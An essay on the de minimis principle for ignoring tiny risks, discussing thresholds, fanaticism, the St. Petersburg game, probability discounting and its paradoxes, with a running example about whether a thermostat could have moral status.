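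The drawback of a vague principle is that people mostly need a threshold for borderline cases. Toxicologists already use a vague standard for chemicals other than carcinogens: "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Adler counts this as a de minimis test in words rather than numbers, but toxicologists rely on the customary division by 100 to apply it. An official therefore still has to pick a number, even if stating the principle vaguely may be more honest about where the line comes from.

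The probability that the thermostat has moral status is as vague as the threshold. A householder who thinks the probability is between one in a thousand and one in a trillion cannot tell whether his case is clear or borderline. Peterson's view helps him only if he can justify a credence so low that the exact position of the threshold makes no difference.

### How the threshold depends on context

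Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that even a one-in-a-trillion risk is not negligible in every context. If the world's population were 10²⁰, a risk of that size to each person would be expected to kill 100 million people. Some writers have treated a much larger risk, a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death, as de minimis. This seems obviously wrong to Lundgren and Stefánsson for the actual world, where it would mean about 800,000 deaths among 8 billion people. It would be easier to defend for a group of 100 people, where probably no one would die from it.

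Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the most plausible form of the principle is a contextual one, on which a risk is de minimis if its probability is below a vague threshold that the context determines. They quote a similar remark by Fiksel, that the label is meaningful only in relation to the activity that causes the risk and the people who bear it. Someone then has to decide whether the relevant context is a single town or the whole country, and Lundgren and Stefánsson think this choice eventually defeats the principle.

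The number of similar risks also matters. Whipple points out in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* that knowing no chemical in the drinking water had an annual cancer risk above 1 in 10 million would be little comfort if there were hundreds of such chemicals. Three hundred chemicals at that level would add up to a risk of about 1 in 500 over a 70-year life. He says that proposed thresholds for radiation are usually higher than those for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation. He would also let the threshold vary with the number of people at risk and with how much confidence the risk estimate deserves.

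Carter and Peterson add that the threshold should depend on what is at stake. If the possible harm is grave, they would require a lower probability and more confidence in the estimate before calling the risk de minimis. But people affected by a decision may disagree about how grave the harm is. In their example, an environmental regulator regards the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon as severe, while a construction company that wants to build there does not. Treating the stakes as high whenever anyone is concerned would make them high nearly always, while averaging everyone's concerns might give a result that hardly changes when the actual danger does.

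The threshold is even harder to set for the thermostat, because what is at stake depends on whether it has interests, which is the point in doubt. Unplugging it matters very little to the householder, but might matter a great deal to the thermostat if it has interests. If he sets the threshold by his own stakes alone, he assumes that the thermostat doesn't matter, but if he counts its possible stakes in full, he treats it as though it does.

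### Probability alone or expected harm

The examples with different populations suggest that the expected number of deaths matters more than each person's probability of dying. Fiksel's version of the principle reflects this by applying the threshold to expected value. If a regulator ignores any risk with an expected toll below a hundredth of a death, she ignores a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 to each person in a group of 100. For 8 billion people, the limit is just under 1 in 800 billion each, which is close to the figure that Peterson considers clearly negligible. A single threshold on total expected harm gives plausible answers in both cases. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that their argument for context applies equally to expected harm. That seems right if the regulator applies the threshold to each person's expected harm, but less clear if she applies it to the total.

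A defender of a threshold on probability alone can reply that ordinary weighing already accounts for severity once an outcome is above the threshold, so also lowering the threshold for severe harms would count severity twice. This is a fair answer for outcomes above the threshold, but severity is not counted at all for outcomes below it. An explosion that would kill millions and a stubbed toe are both ignored if their probabilities are low enough.

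Monton accepts that consequence, arguing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should discount very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities" involved. He is responding to cases in which a remote chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision, and someone who maximises expected utility will probably end up destitute. Fiksel's threshold does not rule out such cases, because the expected toll of any probability above zero will exceed it if the stakes are high enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 100 billion deaths amounts to 0.1 expected deaths, which is ten times the regulator's threshold.

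Expected harm is also harder to estimate than probability, and a decision-maker who has estimated it has already done most of the weighing that the de minimis principle was meant to spare her.

Whether the threshold applies to probability or to expected harm could determine whether the possible harm to a thermostat can be ignored. Suppose a householder has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that unplugging the device would harm it, but thinks the harm would be at most a thousandth as bad as stubbing a toe. A probability threshold of one in a million would not let him ignore the harm, since his credence is far higher. The expected harm, however, is at most a millionth of a stubbed toe, which is below almost any threshold of Fiksel's kind. But he has no evidence that the harm would be so slight. A device that registers only temperature might have only faint feelings, if it had any, or it might have a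 single feeling with nothing to distract from it.

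## Why ignore any risk at all?

Any act could turn out badly in countless ways. Before unplugging a thermostat, a householder could ask whether the pipes will freeze, whether a loose wire will shock him, whether there is asbestos behind the wall plate, or whether the device will suffer. If he investigated everything he could think of, he would never unplug it. Menkes and Frey pointed out that regulators have the same problem on a larger scale.

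Decision theorists have another reason, besides the practical one, for ignoring small risks. Someone who gives every possibility its full weight may have to give up something certain and valuable to guard against a disaster that will almost certainly never happen.

### What a perfectly rational regulator would do

Adler argues that the only promising justification for a threshold is that it saves time and effort in deciding. He begins by imagining an official with unlimited powers of reasoning. She doesn't know everything, and may be unsure whether a chemical causes cancer, but she can assign a probability to every way the world might go and do any calculation instantly and without effort. Adler asks whether she should ignore improbable outcomes under any of the main kinds of moral theory.

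Suppose that she ought to promote people's welfare. Take any possible outcome of a policy, such as an epidemic of cancer. The expected welfare of the policy is

p × W₁ + (1 − p) × W₂

where p is the probability of the epidemic if she adopts the policy, W₁ is the expected welfare if the epidemic happens, and W₂ is the expected welfare if it doesn't. As p gets smaller, W₁ counts for less, but its weight never drops suddenly to zero.

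For example, suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a new dye that is worth $1 million to the public unless it causes an epidemic, which would cost $10 billion. If the probability of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000, approving the dye has an expected loss of about $9 million, so she bans it. If the probability is 1 in a million, the risk reduces the expected benefit by only about $10,000, so she approves it. She has still counted the risk, and she would have banned the dye if it had been worth only $5,000.

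A defender of thresholds might say that a policymaker who ignored one-in-a-million risks would nearly always choose the right policy. Adler replies that this doesn't help a policymaker who can work out the right policy without effort or expense, because any rule that differs from the full calculation will sometimes recommend something worse. He thinks the same is true if the policymaker cares about people's health rather than their welfare in general.

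Rights-based theories seem more favourable to thresholds, since it is natural to think that I wrong you only if I expose you to a large enough risk. Adler's counterexample is a man who risks someone else's life for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it does explode, he has surely wronged his victim.

Adler thinks most small risks are excusable because the activities that cause them have benefits. He imagines a chemical that harms only people with a very rare mutation. One form just kills them early, while another also makes them much healthier until they die. A threshold would excuse a polluter who released either form, because any given person is so unlikely to have the mutation. But a polluter who released the form with no benefits seems to have no excuse.

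The philosopher David McCarthy holds that any risk of death to another person, however small, needs a justification, which large enough benefits can provide. Adler illustrates this with a factory process that kills ten more people a year than a cleaner one but saves $70 million. If a life is worth $6 million, the harm comes to $60 million. Anyone who takes rights seriously will want a ratio of benefits to harm much higher than 7 to 6, so the process is wrong. If the expected deaths fell to 0.1 a year with the same savings, the ratio would be 700 to 6, which might be enough. If the savings also fell a hundredfold, the ratio would return to 7 to 6, and the process would be wrong even though nobody near the factory faced a risk above 1 in a million.

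Contract theories, which hold that the right policies are those people would agree to in advance, don't clearly support thresholds either. If these people each maximise their own expected utility, they use the same kind of formula as the official. If they follow John Rawls and compare each policy's worst possible outcome, they have to consider every outcome with a probability above zero, so remote possibilities matter more to them. Adler leaves open whether some other versions, such as contracts among altruists, would support thresholds.

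### Thresholds as short cuts

Adler points out that no human brain could store even one complete history of the world, let alone all the possible ones. Real officials therefore have to simplify, and they can do this by ignoring improbable outcomes, just as an analyst leaves out improbable dose-response curves.

An agency can also use a threshold to decide which risks deserve a full analysis. Whether this saves money depends on how many risks it screens out. Suppose an agency has 100 chemicals to assess, and each chemical costs $1 million to analyze fully and $100,000 to test quickly. If the quick test screens out half of them, the total cost falls from $100 million to $60 million. If it screens out only five, the total rises to $105 million.

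A shortcut can save effort and still be bad. An official could save effort by deciding everything with a coin flip, or by ignoring any cancer risk below 1 in 10. Adler also warns against ignoring many improbable outcomes that together are fairly probable, especially if most of them are worse than the outcomes still considered.

A threshold is presumably a good shortcut if it saves more than is lost through the mistakes it causes. But to work out those losses in a particular case, the official has to know which policy a full analysis would recommend, and she can only learn that by doing the full analysis. If she uses a simpler method to choose her shortcut, she needs a reason for choosing that method over the alternatives. Economists have a theory of when information is worth gathering, but Adler says it doesn't help, because applying it means repeating the full calculation for every result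 the new information might bring.

Adler also does not expect thresholds to control biased or lazy officials, because risk assessments are so open to dispute. Adler concludes that some thresholds are probably justified, but that nobody knows which ones or even how to identify them.

This objection is strong against anyone who claims to have proved that one in a million is the right number, but weaker against someone who wants only rough evidence that a threshold works. An agency could fully analyze a random sample of the risks it normally ignores and count how often it would have acted differently. If that happened in one case in a thousand, the threshold would look sensible. The householder can't do much of this for his thermostat, because a fuller analysis of whether it has experiences would rest on the same guesses about consciousness as a quick one.

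### When the short cut agrees with full weighing

A threshold does no damage if a full comparison of costs and benefits would have led to the same decision. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $6 million and a precaution costs $6 for each person it protects. The precaution is worth taking if it removes a risk of death greater than $6 divided by $6 million, or 1 in a million. A threshold of 1 in a million then leads to the same decisions as a full comparison. If the precaution costs $600 a person, it is worth taking only against risks above 1 in 10,000, so the threshold is still harmless because every risk it excludes is too small to justify the expense. But if the precaution costs 6 cents a person, it is worth taking against any risk above 1 in 100 million, and an agency with the same threshold will miss many chances to save lives cheaply.

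Mumpower judges that a de minimis strategy will usually be beneficial or harmless. But he warns that the total risk people bear can become much larger than the nominal threshold, because small risks add up over the years, just as they do across Whipple's hundreds of chemicals. If an agency approves twenty products a year, each with a lifetime risk just under 1 in a million, someone who uses them all will face a risk of about 1 in 2,500 after twenty years. Mumpower therefore recommends judging a strategy by all the risks it allows over time, taken together.

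### A minute chance of a vast harm

The time and effort needed to assess a risk cannot justify ignoring one that someone has already analysed. To justify ignoring such a risk, defenders of thresholds usually appeal to cases in which expected value seems to give the wrong answer even when it is easy to calculate.

A long shot often has the higher expected value, and choosing it often seems right. An introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares a charity that will certainly save one life with one that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The long shot will probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives, and many people would choose it.

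Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a more extreme choice, between saving a thousand lives for certain and a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. To apply the same numbers to harms, suppose a government can either prevent a thousand certain deaths or remove a 1 in 10¹⁸ risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10²⁷ people in the distant future. The expected toll of the catastrophe is 10²⁷ × 10⁻¹⁸, or a billion deaths. That is a million times the thousand deaths the government could certainly prevent, so to maximize expected value it would have to let the thousand people die. Yet even if it had removed a separate risk of this size every second since the Big Bang, it would probably not have prevented any catastrophes.

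*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger benefit that would be better to have at that probability than the smaller one for certain. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

### From the St. Petersburg game to Monton

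Mathematicians met a version of this problem in the eighteenth century. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if the first head comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. A one-half chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected value, and a one-quarter chance of $4 adds another $1. Every further flip also adds $1, so the expected value is infinite, and she should apparently pay any price to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* remarks that it seems absurd, though not logically contradictory, to pay millions for a game in which three players out of four win $4 or less.

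Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg problem, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. According to *st petersburg paradox* (2017), a post on the history of the game, the French naturalist Buffon later thought that people could reasonably ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000. His contemporary d'Alembert compared a 1 per cent chance of 99,000 coins with a 99 per cent chance of 1,000. Both are worth 990 coins on average, but d'Alembert thought that no reasonable man would prefer the first.

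Under Buffon's threshold, a player ignores every result with a probability below 1 in 10,000, which makes the game worth about $13. The chance that the first head comes on the thirteenth flip is 1 in 8,192, and on the fourteenth it is 1 in 16,384, so the player counts only the first thirteen results, which contribute $1 each. Buffon's threshold is at the top of the range that Monton catalogues. With the threshold at the bottom, 1 in 10 quadrillion, the player counts fifty-three results and the game is worth about $53. Lowering the threshold by a factor of a trillion adds only $40 to the game's value, so the exact threshold matters less here than it does for the thermostat.

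Monton named this approach Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli (Wikipedia, *Nicolausian discounting*). In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he also applies it to Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

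Monton's main argument starts from a common defence of expected value, that people who maximise it do best in the long run. He replies that people live only once, and not for very long. If a woman takes a gamble with a 1 in 10 billion chance of success every day for eighty years, the chance that she ever wins is about 1 in 340,000. She will almost certainly never win, even if the prize is so large that each gamble has an enormous expected value.

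Wilkinson answers that this may be a good point about a person's own life but is less convincing in ethics. How well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take such gambles, some of the gambles will succeed. But this reply requires the gambles to be independent, and precautions on behalf of thermostats are not. If thermostats of a certain kind feel nothing, no precaution for them will do any good, however many people take precautions.

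Smith defends discounting in another way, arguing that decision rules have to tolerate some imprecision. Everyone agrees that people may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero. But people cannot tell a probability of zero from one minutely above it, so a reasonable rule must also let them ignore probabilities within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of its own. If people may ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, the same tolerance for imprecision should let them ignore anything below 2 in 10,000. Repeating this step enough times would let them ignore outcomes of any probability.

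Wilkinson adds that on the version Smith seems to prefer, the threshold varies with the decision. When a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one. This version deals with the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible outcomes, but it would not let the householder ignore anything, because there are only two possibilities, that the thermostat suffers or that it doesn't, and neither would be below the threshold.

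For many people, the best argument against fanaticism is that it seems crazy. Wilkinson thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to support this argument. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results show that people tend to treat small probabilities as zero when they shouldn't. But the government in the example above would be giving up a thousand lives for a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance, and someone who understands exactly how small that is may still find the choice absurd.

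### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Avoiding fanaticism also creates problems, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying man receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1 per cent chance of not working. This seems an excellent trade, so the man accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years, with the chance of success cut by another 0.1 per cent of its current level, and keeps making offers on the same terms.

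| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks better than the one before, since it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny increase in risk. But after 50,000 trades the man has given up a certain year of life for a practically worthless ticket, and he dies that night.

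Beckstead and Thomas show that each of the man's options has a serious drawback. He can take all the trades, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. He can refuse one of them, which means turning down a vastly larger prize, no matter how large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. They call this timidity. Or he can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the final ticket is not better than the original. That means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They don't examine this last option in depth, but they are not inclined to accept it.

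Someone who follows Buffon's rule is timid. After 9,205 trades, the ticket has slightly more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The next trade would take it just below the threshold, so the new ticket counts as worthless under Buffon's rule even though it offers ten times as many years. But if the man maximises expected value until he reaches the threshold, he still accepts all 9,205 earlier trades and is left with a 99.99 per cent chance of dying that night. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 rules out the most extreme gambles but still permits some that most people would consider mad.

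Another way to be timid is to hold that there is a limit to how much value additional years can add. Once a ticket's prize has 99.95 per cent of the greatest possible value, no better prize could justify cutting the chance of winning by a further 0.1 per cent. Such a limit may be plausible for happy years, which might eventually become tedious. Beckstead and Thomas find it much less plausible for suffering, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when it follows many others. This is relevant to the thermostat because people worry about harming it.

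Their argument also applies to suffering. Suppose a man faces a 50 per cent chance of a thousand years of pain and can exchange it for a 50.05 per cent chance of a hundred years. Almost anyone would accept. A series of such trades in reverse leads from one certain year of pain to a minute chance of an astronomical amount, and each step seems to make things worse. Anyone who thinks the minute chance is no worse than the certain year has to say which step did not make things worse.

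### Headaches and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson gives a similar argument about saving lives, but admits that people might reasonably reject one of its steps, so he adds other arguments. One is that a strict threshold makes some decisions absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Under Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 9,999 chance of curing one headache is better than a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving eight billion lives, because the rule counts the second chance as zero. Peterson's vague threshold would make this jump less sharp but wouldn't remove it.

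A limit on value avoids the jump but makes choices depend on scale. A 90 per cent chance of saving two lives may be better than saving one for certain. But if we multiply both numbers of lives by the same factor until the value of saving the smaller number is close to the limit, saving twice as many adds almost no value, so the certain option becomes better. Wilkinson finds it strange that the ranking changes even though one option would still save twice as many lives as the other.

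His most surprising argument concerns someone who judges options by the total good in all of history, including the past, and is very unsure how much good there was in ancient Egypt. She can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in a million chance of saving a vast number. Whatever level of total good we choose, saving one life brings the total up to that level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by one life or less. If she is uncertain enough about the past, the chance of this might be 1 in 10 million. The gamble brings the total up to that level if it succeeds and the shortfall is no larger than the number of lives it saves. If the chance of such a shortfall is a half, the gamble has a 1 in 2 million chance of reaching the level, five times the chance from saving one life.

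For some kinds of uncertainty about the past, the gamble is more likely to reach every such level. It is then very hard to deny that the gamble is better, even for someone who would reject it if she knew exactly what had happened in Egypt. So for a person who rejects fanaticism, the right choice may depend on how much she knows about a civilisation that her choice cannot affect. She may even have to prefer the gamble now while knowing that she would stop preferring it whatever she learned about the past. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism.

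Beckstead and Thomas take a more balanced view. They object that recklessness ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every finite benefit, and that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one option is at least as good as another in every respect. But they also point out that recklessness may be hard to avoid. Someone who maximises expected utility when unsure which theory of value is right will have to act recklessly if she gives recklessness any credence.

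Discounters also face the more basic question of which improbable results to ignore, because in some lotteries every possible result is improbable, as *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) observes.

### A rule of thumb or a principle

One reason to ignore a tiny probability of moral status is that considering it takes time. A householder who adjusts his thermostat five times a day and spends two minutes each time wondering whether it has moral status would spend about sixty hours a year on the question. It makes sense for him to adopt a rule of thumb and stop thinking about it. This reason is much weaker when investigating the question takes few resources compared with what is at stake. For example, a manufacturer planning ten million thermostats could commission a £100,000 study for a penny per device.

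If he relied on the argument from fanaticism instead, he could ignore the possibility on principle, even after thinking it through and however terrible the harm might be. But his credence would have to be below a particular threshold, and he would face the problems about headaches and trades with the devil. If his credence is 1 in a million, he could ignore the thermostat under Buffon's threshold, but not under one at the bottom of Monton's range.

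A householder deciding whether to replace a single device will rarely need the de minimis principle. If replacing his thermostat saves £30 and has a 1 in a billion chance of harming something that matters, keeping it has the higher expected value only if the harm would be equivalent to losing more than £30 billion. Fanaticism becomes a serious worry only if a device might be capable of immense suffering, or if the decision affects a vast number of possible minds. For an ordinary thermostat, a rule of thumb not to think about such small risks is enough, and it is easier to revise. If scientists found some reason to think that such devices have feelings, the householder could reconsider the question straight away, whereas under the principle he would go on ignoring the risk until his credence rose above the threshold.

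## Objections to ignoring small risks, and the replies

A principle has to hold in every case, unlike a rule of thumb, which people can drop when it gives a bad answer. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the de minimis principle, which says to ignore tiny risks, does not hold in every case. They set aside the arguments in its favour, such as the one from the St. Petersburg game, partly because infinite games matter little in practice and partly because they think the principle's faults are serious enough to reject it despite those arguments. They also doubt that a threshold is much use as a rule of thumb.

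### Two paints and two thermostats

Lundgren and Stefánsson compare two options, A and B, that are identical except that B carries a tiny risk. The numbers in their table rank the outcomes from better (1) to worse (−1).

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Someone who ignores state 3 because its probability is below the threshold must count A and B as equally good. But A turns out at least as well as B in every state and better in state 3, so by the principle of state-wise dominance she should prefer A. Lundgren and Stefánsson hold that no good rule for handling risk should violate this principle.

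A defender might say that real people never know for certain that one option dominates another. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply with an example in which a committee choosing paint for a playground asks a risk analyst to rank the paints by their health effects alone. Two paints are equally healthy, except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. State 3 is the possibility that a child with the condition enters the playground. An analyst who ignores this risk has to report that the paints are equally good.

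The householder could face the same choice when buying a thermostat, if models A and B were equally accurate and sold at the same price. Model B has an extra circuit that detects faults, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 million chance that this circuit gives the device something like pain. He thinks any other source of feeling would be present in both models or in neither. If he ignored probabilities below one in a million, he would have no reason to choose model A, although he would lose nothing by choosing it and might spare something pain.

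He might also slightly suspect that model A suffers because it lacks the circuit. Then A no longer does at least as well in every state. But if he thinks this is less likely than the reverse, and the pains would be equally bad, A still gives him the better chance of avoiding harm, so a related principle, stochastic dominance, favours A.

In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith, who argued that decision rules must tolerate imprecision) offers defenders two replies. One is to accept that if it is legitimate to ignore state 3, it is also legitimate to treat A and B as equivalent. This reply is consistent, but anyone who thinks the analyst should mention the cancer risk will take the equivalence as a reason to reject the principle.

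His other reply is to let ignored risks break ties. The householder first compares the thermostats without the tiny risk. If they come out equal, he compares them again with the risk included, and chooses model A.

This gives the right answer in the shop, but only because the models are otherwise exactly equal. If model B cost a penny less, there would be no tie, and the householder would buy it however terrible the pain might be. He also has to estimate the tiny risk whenever there is a tie, so he saves less effort. Smith answers that ties are unusual and that saving effort was never his main reason for ignoring small risks.

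### What it costs to repair the principle

Breaking ties does not even prevent every violation of dominance. Petra Kosonen's *How to Discount Small Probabilities* works through a series of ways to ignore small probabilities and finds a serious cost in each. In one of her examples, a person chooses between two lottery tickets and ignores any prize with a probability below 3 per cent. (She uses an unrealistically high threshold to keep the arithmetic simple.)

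| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket Y | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Ticket Y is at least as good as X in every column and better in the second. But the $100 prize has a probability of only 1 per cent with X and 2 per cent with Y, so the person ignores it in both cases. X then has a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 49 per cent chance of nothing, which give an expected value of about $5.05 when scaled up to sum to 1. Y has a 49 per cent chance of each, which gives exactly $5. The person chooses X because improving a prize from $10 to $100 in Y made it too improbable to count. The tie-break doesn't apply, since the two expected values differ.

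One solution is to ignore improbable states of the world rather than improbable prizes. The person then ignores the two middle columns for both tickets, finds the tickets tied, and breaks the tie in favour of Y. But she must decide what counts as a single state. A natural answer is to treat two possibilities as one state if the difference between them doesn't affect the options she is comparing. Kosonen shows that this can make her preferences cyclical. In one example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold for ignoring a state is 2 per cent.

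| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Green ticket | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Blue ticket | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares red with green, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 per cent, which is just large enough to count. Red is worth $20 and green $10, so she prefers red. When she compares green with blue, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1 per cent, so she ignores it and prefers green, which pays $10 rather than $1. When she compares blue with red, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and she ignores both. She prefers blue because it then pays $1 and red pays nothing. She therefore prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red.

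If she instead compared all three tickets at once, numbers 1 and 2 would be separate states, and she would choose green. But if the seller withdrew the blue ticket, which she did not want, she would switch to red.

Kosonen thinks the most plausible versions ignore only extreme results. In *tail discounting*, a person orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. In *stochastic discounting*, she caps improbable extremes at the most extreme outcome that is likely enough to count. Both methods avoid the problems with the tickets above, but they violate Independence, the axiom that if one option is better than another, it should remain better when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

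Suppose a woman who uses stochastic discounting holds a ticket with a 98 per cent chance of paying $1. In the remaining 2 per cent of cases, the seller tosses a coin, and she wins $1 on heads and loses $1 million on tails. Her overall chance of losing $1 million is 1 per cent. She ignores it because her threshold is 2 per cent, so she values the ticket at 99 cents. Without the coin toss, she would value the ticket at only 98 cents. She therefore prefers the ticket with the toss, however large the loss. Yet she would refuse the coin toss on its own.

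A swindler can exploit this. He offers to replace her ticket with an otherwise identical one that always pays half a cent less. If she refuses and the 2 per cent case arises, he will let her cancel the coin toss for free. She knows she would cancel it, which would in effect turn her present ticket into the one worth 98 cents. So she accepts the replacement, which she values at about 98.5 cents. She has paid half a cent to give up a free chance to escape a million-dollar gamble. If she had refused both offers, she would have had the same gamble without the fee.

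She could avoid the fee by resolving in advance not to cancel the toss. But Kosonen objects that she would then have to go through with an even chance of losing $1 million when she could walk away without losing anything. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that such exploitation makes discounting small probabilities less plausible.

Expected value theory also has difficulties. Kosonen notes that people who put no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be are open to exploitation too. Monton says that standard expected utility theory also violates dominance. If a dart can land on any of infinitely many points, its probability of hitting any particular one is zero. A free ticket that pays $1 if the dart hits that point therefore has an expected value of zero, the same as no ticket, even though the ticket could pay and can't lose money. But this example does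 little to help a householder who ignores a 1 in 10 million chance of pain, because that probability is above zero and under expected utility theory he should buy model A.

Someone could also rule out every dominated option first and ignore small probabilities only when choosing among the rest. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, but concedes that some people may think it worth the loss of simplicity. It is probably good enough for the choice between two thermostats, although it too would fail if model B were a penny cheaper, because B would then no longer be dominated.

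### One village or the whole country

Lundgren and Stefánsson's second argument concerns the context that determines the threshold. Suppose a country has 10,000 villages of 1,000 people, and a new pesticide gives each person an independent 1 in a million chance of dying. The chance that someone dies depends on how many people a decision covers.

| Decision covers | People | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one person dies |
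|---|---|---|---|
| One village | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One hundred villages | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| The whole country | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A village council can be 99.9 per cent sure that the pesticide will kill nobody in its village, so it may well treat the risk as de minimis. If every council does the same, about ten people die. No council has misjudged the probabilities, but together they have ignored a death that was almost certain to happen. (The sum depends on the risks being independent, which they presumably are not for thermostats of the same design.)

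Lundgren and Stefánsson take it as obvious that a practically certain death cannot be de minimis, so it seems that a regulator should apply the principle to the whole country. But she would then have to consider the pesticide's effects on present and future generations, along with all the other chemicals that she and her successors are likely to approve. No human could do this, and perhaps not even a perfect reasoner could if the future is not yet settled. A global threshold would also remove the saving in decision costs, which Adler considers a potential justification for some version of the principle. If the regulator is free to choose between the two levels, she can reach opposite conclusions about the same pesticide.

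The same thing can happen with small chances of doing good. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence stations, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 stations, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. If they all fire, the chance of success is 99.3 per cent. But each crew's chance is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. If firing has any downside and every crew follows his rule, none of them will fire and the asteroid will hit.

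Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle from the standpoint of risk analysis. They point out that the debate has mostly relied on probability-based frameworks, and they add views that treat risk as a matter of uncertainty. They consider the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, reply by clarifying their argument that the principle causes problems whether it is applied locally or globally.

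Requiring good knowledge before anyone ignores a risk would prevent some mistakes, such as an agency dismissing a chemical on the strength of one poor study. But it would not help the villagers, because that example assumes that everyone knows the risk exactly. Lundgren and Stefánsson made this point in their original article, arguing that the same problems arise at any level of uncertainty for which someone sets a threshold. In the thermostat example, the requirement would probably prevent the householder from ignoring the risk, because the householder knows so little about what it takes to have experiences.

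A more promising reply is that a regulator can allow for accumulation without predicting everything. If she wants at most a 1 in 100 chance that the pesticide kills anyone in the country, she can allow each village a ten-thousandth of that, or 1 in a million, which is about 1 in a billion for each villager. To set these limits, she needs a rough count of the villages, and perhaps of similar chemicals, but no detailed forecast. According to the National Academies, the FDA takes a broadly similar approach, setting strict criteria that account for how risks might accumulate.

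This seems a workable way to run an agency, but it concedes a lot to Lundgren and Stefánsson. The village's threshold is now a share of a national total that someone has already judged tolerable. The council can then ignore a risk of 1 in a billion because of how it fits into that total, and it could not have learned this by looking only at its own village.

### Dividing a risk until it disappears

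A council can make a risk look small by considering only a few people, and anyone can do something similar by describing an outcome in more detail. Smith imagines drilling into a wall to hang a painting. Of similar houses nearby, 1 in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of these contain blue asbestos and half contain brown, which is equally harmful. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000, he has to consider the risk of releasing asbestos. But the risks of releasing blue and brown asbestos are each only 1 in 20,000, so he can ignore both if he lists them separately.

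If a large risk is divided into specific enough outcomes, the probability of each can fall below the threshold for ignoring it. Kosonen cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. A century contains about 877,000 hours. If the catastrophe is equally likely in each hour, the chance for a given hour is about 1 in 26 million, so a threshold of one in a million would exclude the risk in every hour.

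The householder can do the same with his thermostat. Suppose he has a credence of 1 in 100,000 that unplugging it causes pain, which is ten times his threshold of 1 in a million. If he divides this possibility into twenty equally likely cases by how long the pain lasts, each has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so he can ignore them all.

Ignoring improbable outcomes can rule out good ones as easily as bad ones. In a game described by Pruss (2022), a machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and a very large number, such as 2 million, and the player wins that many dollars. With a maximum of 2 million, the average prize is about $1 million and the worst result is a loss of $1. But each result has a probability below one in a million, so a player who uses that threshold to ignore results has none left to consider. Pruss considers letting her ignore improbable results only until their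 combined probability reaches the threshold, but objects that this doesn't settle which ones she should ignore.

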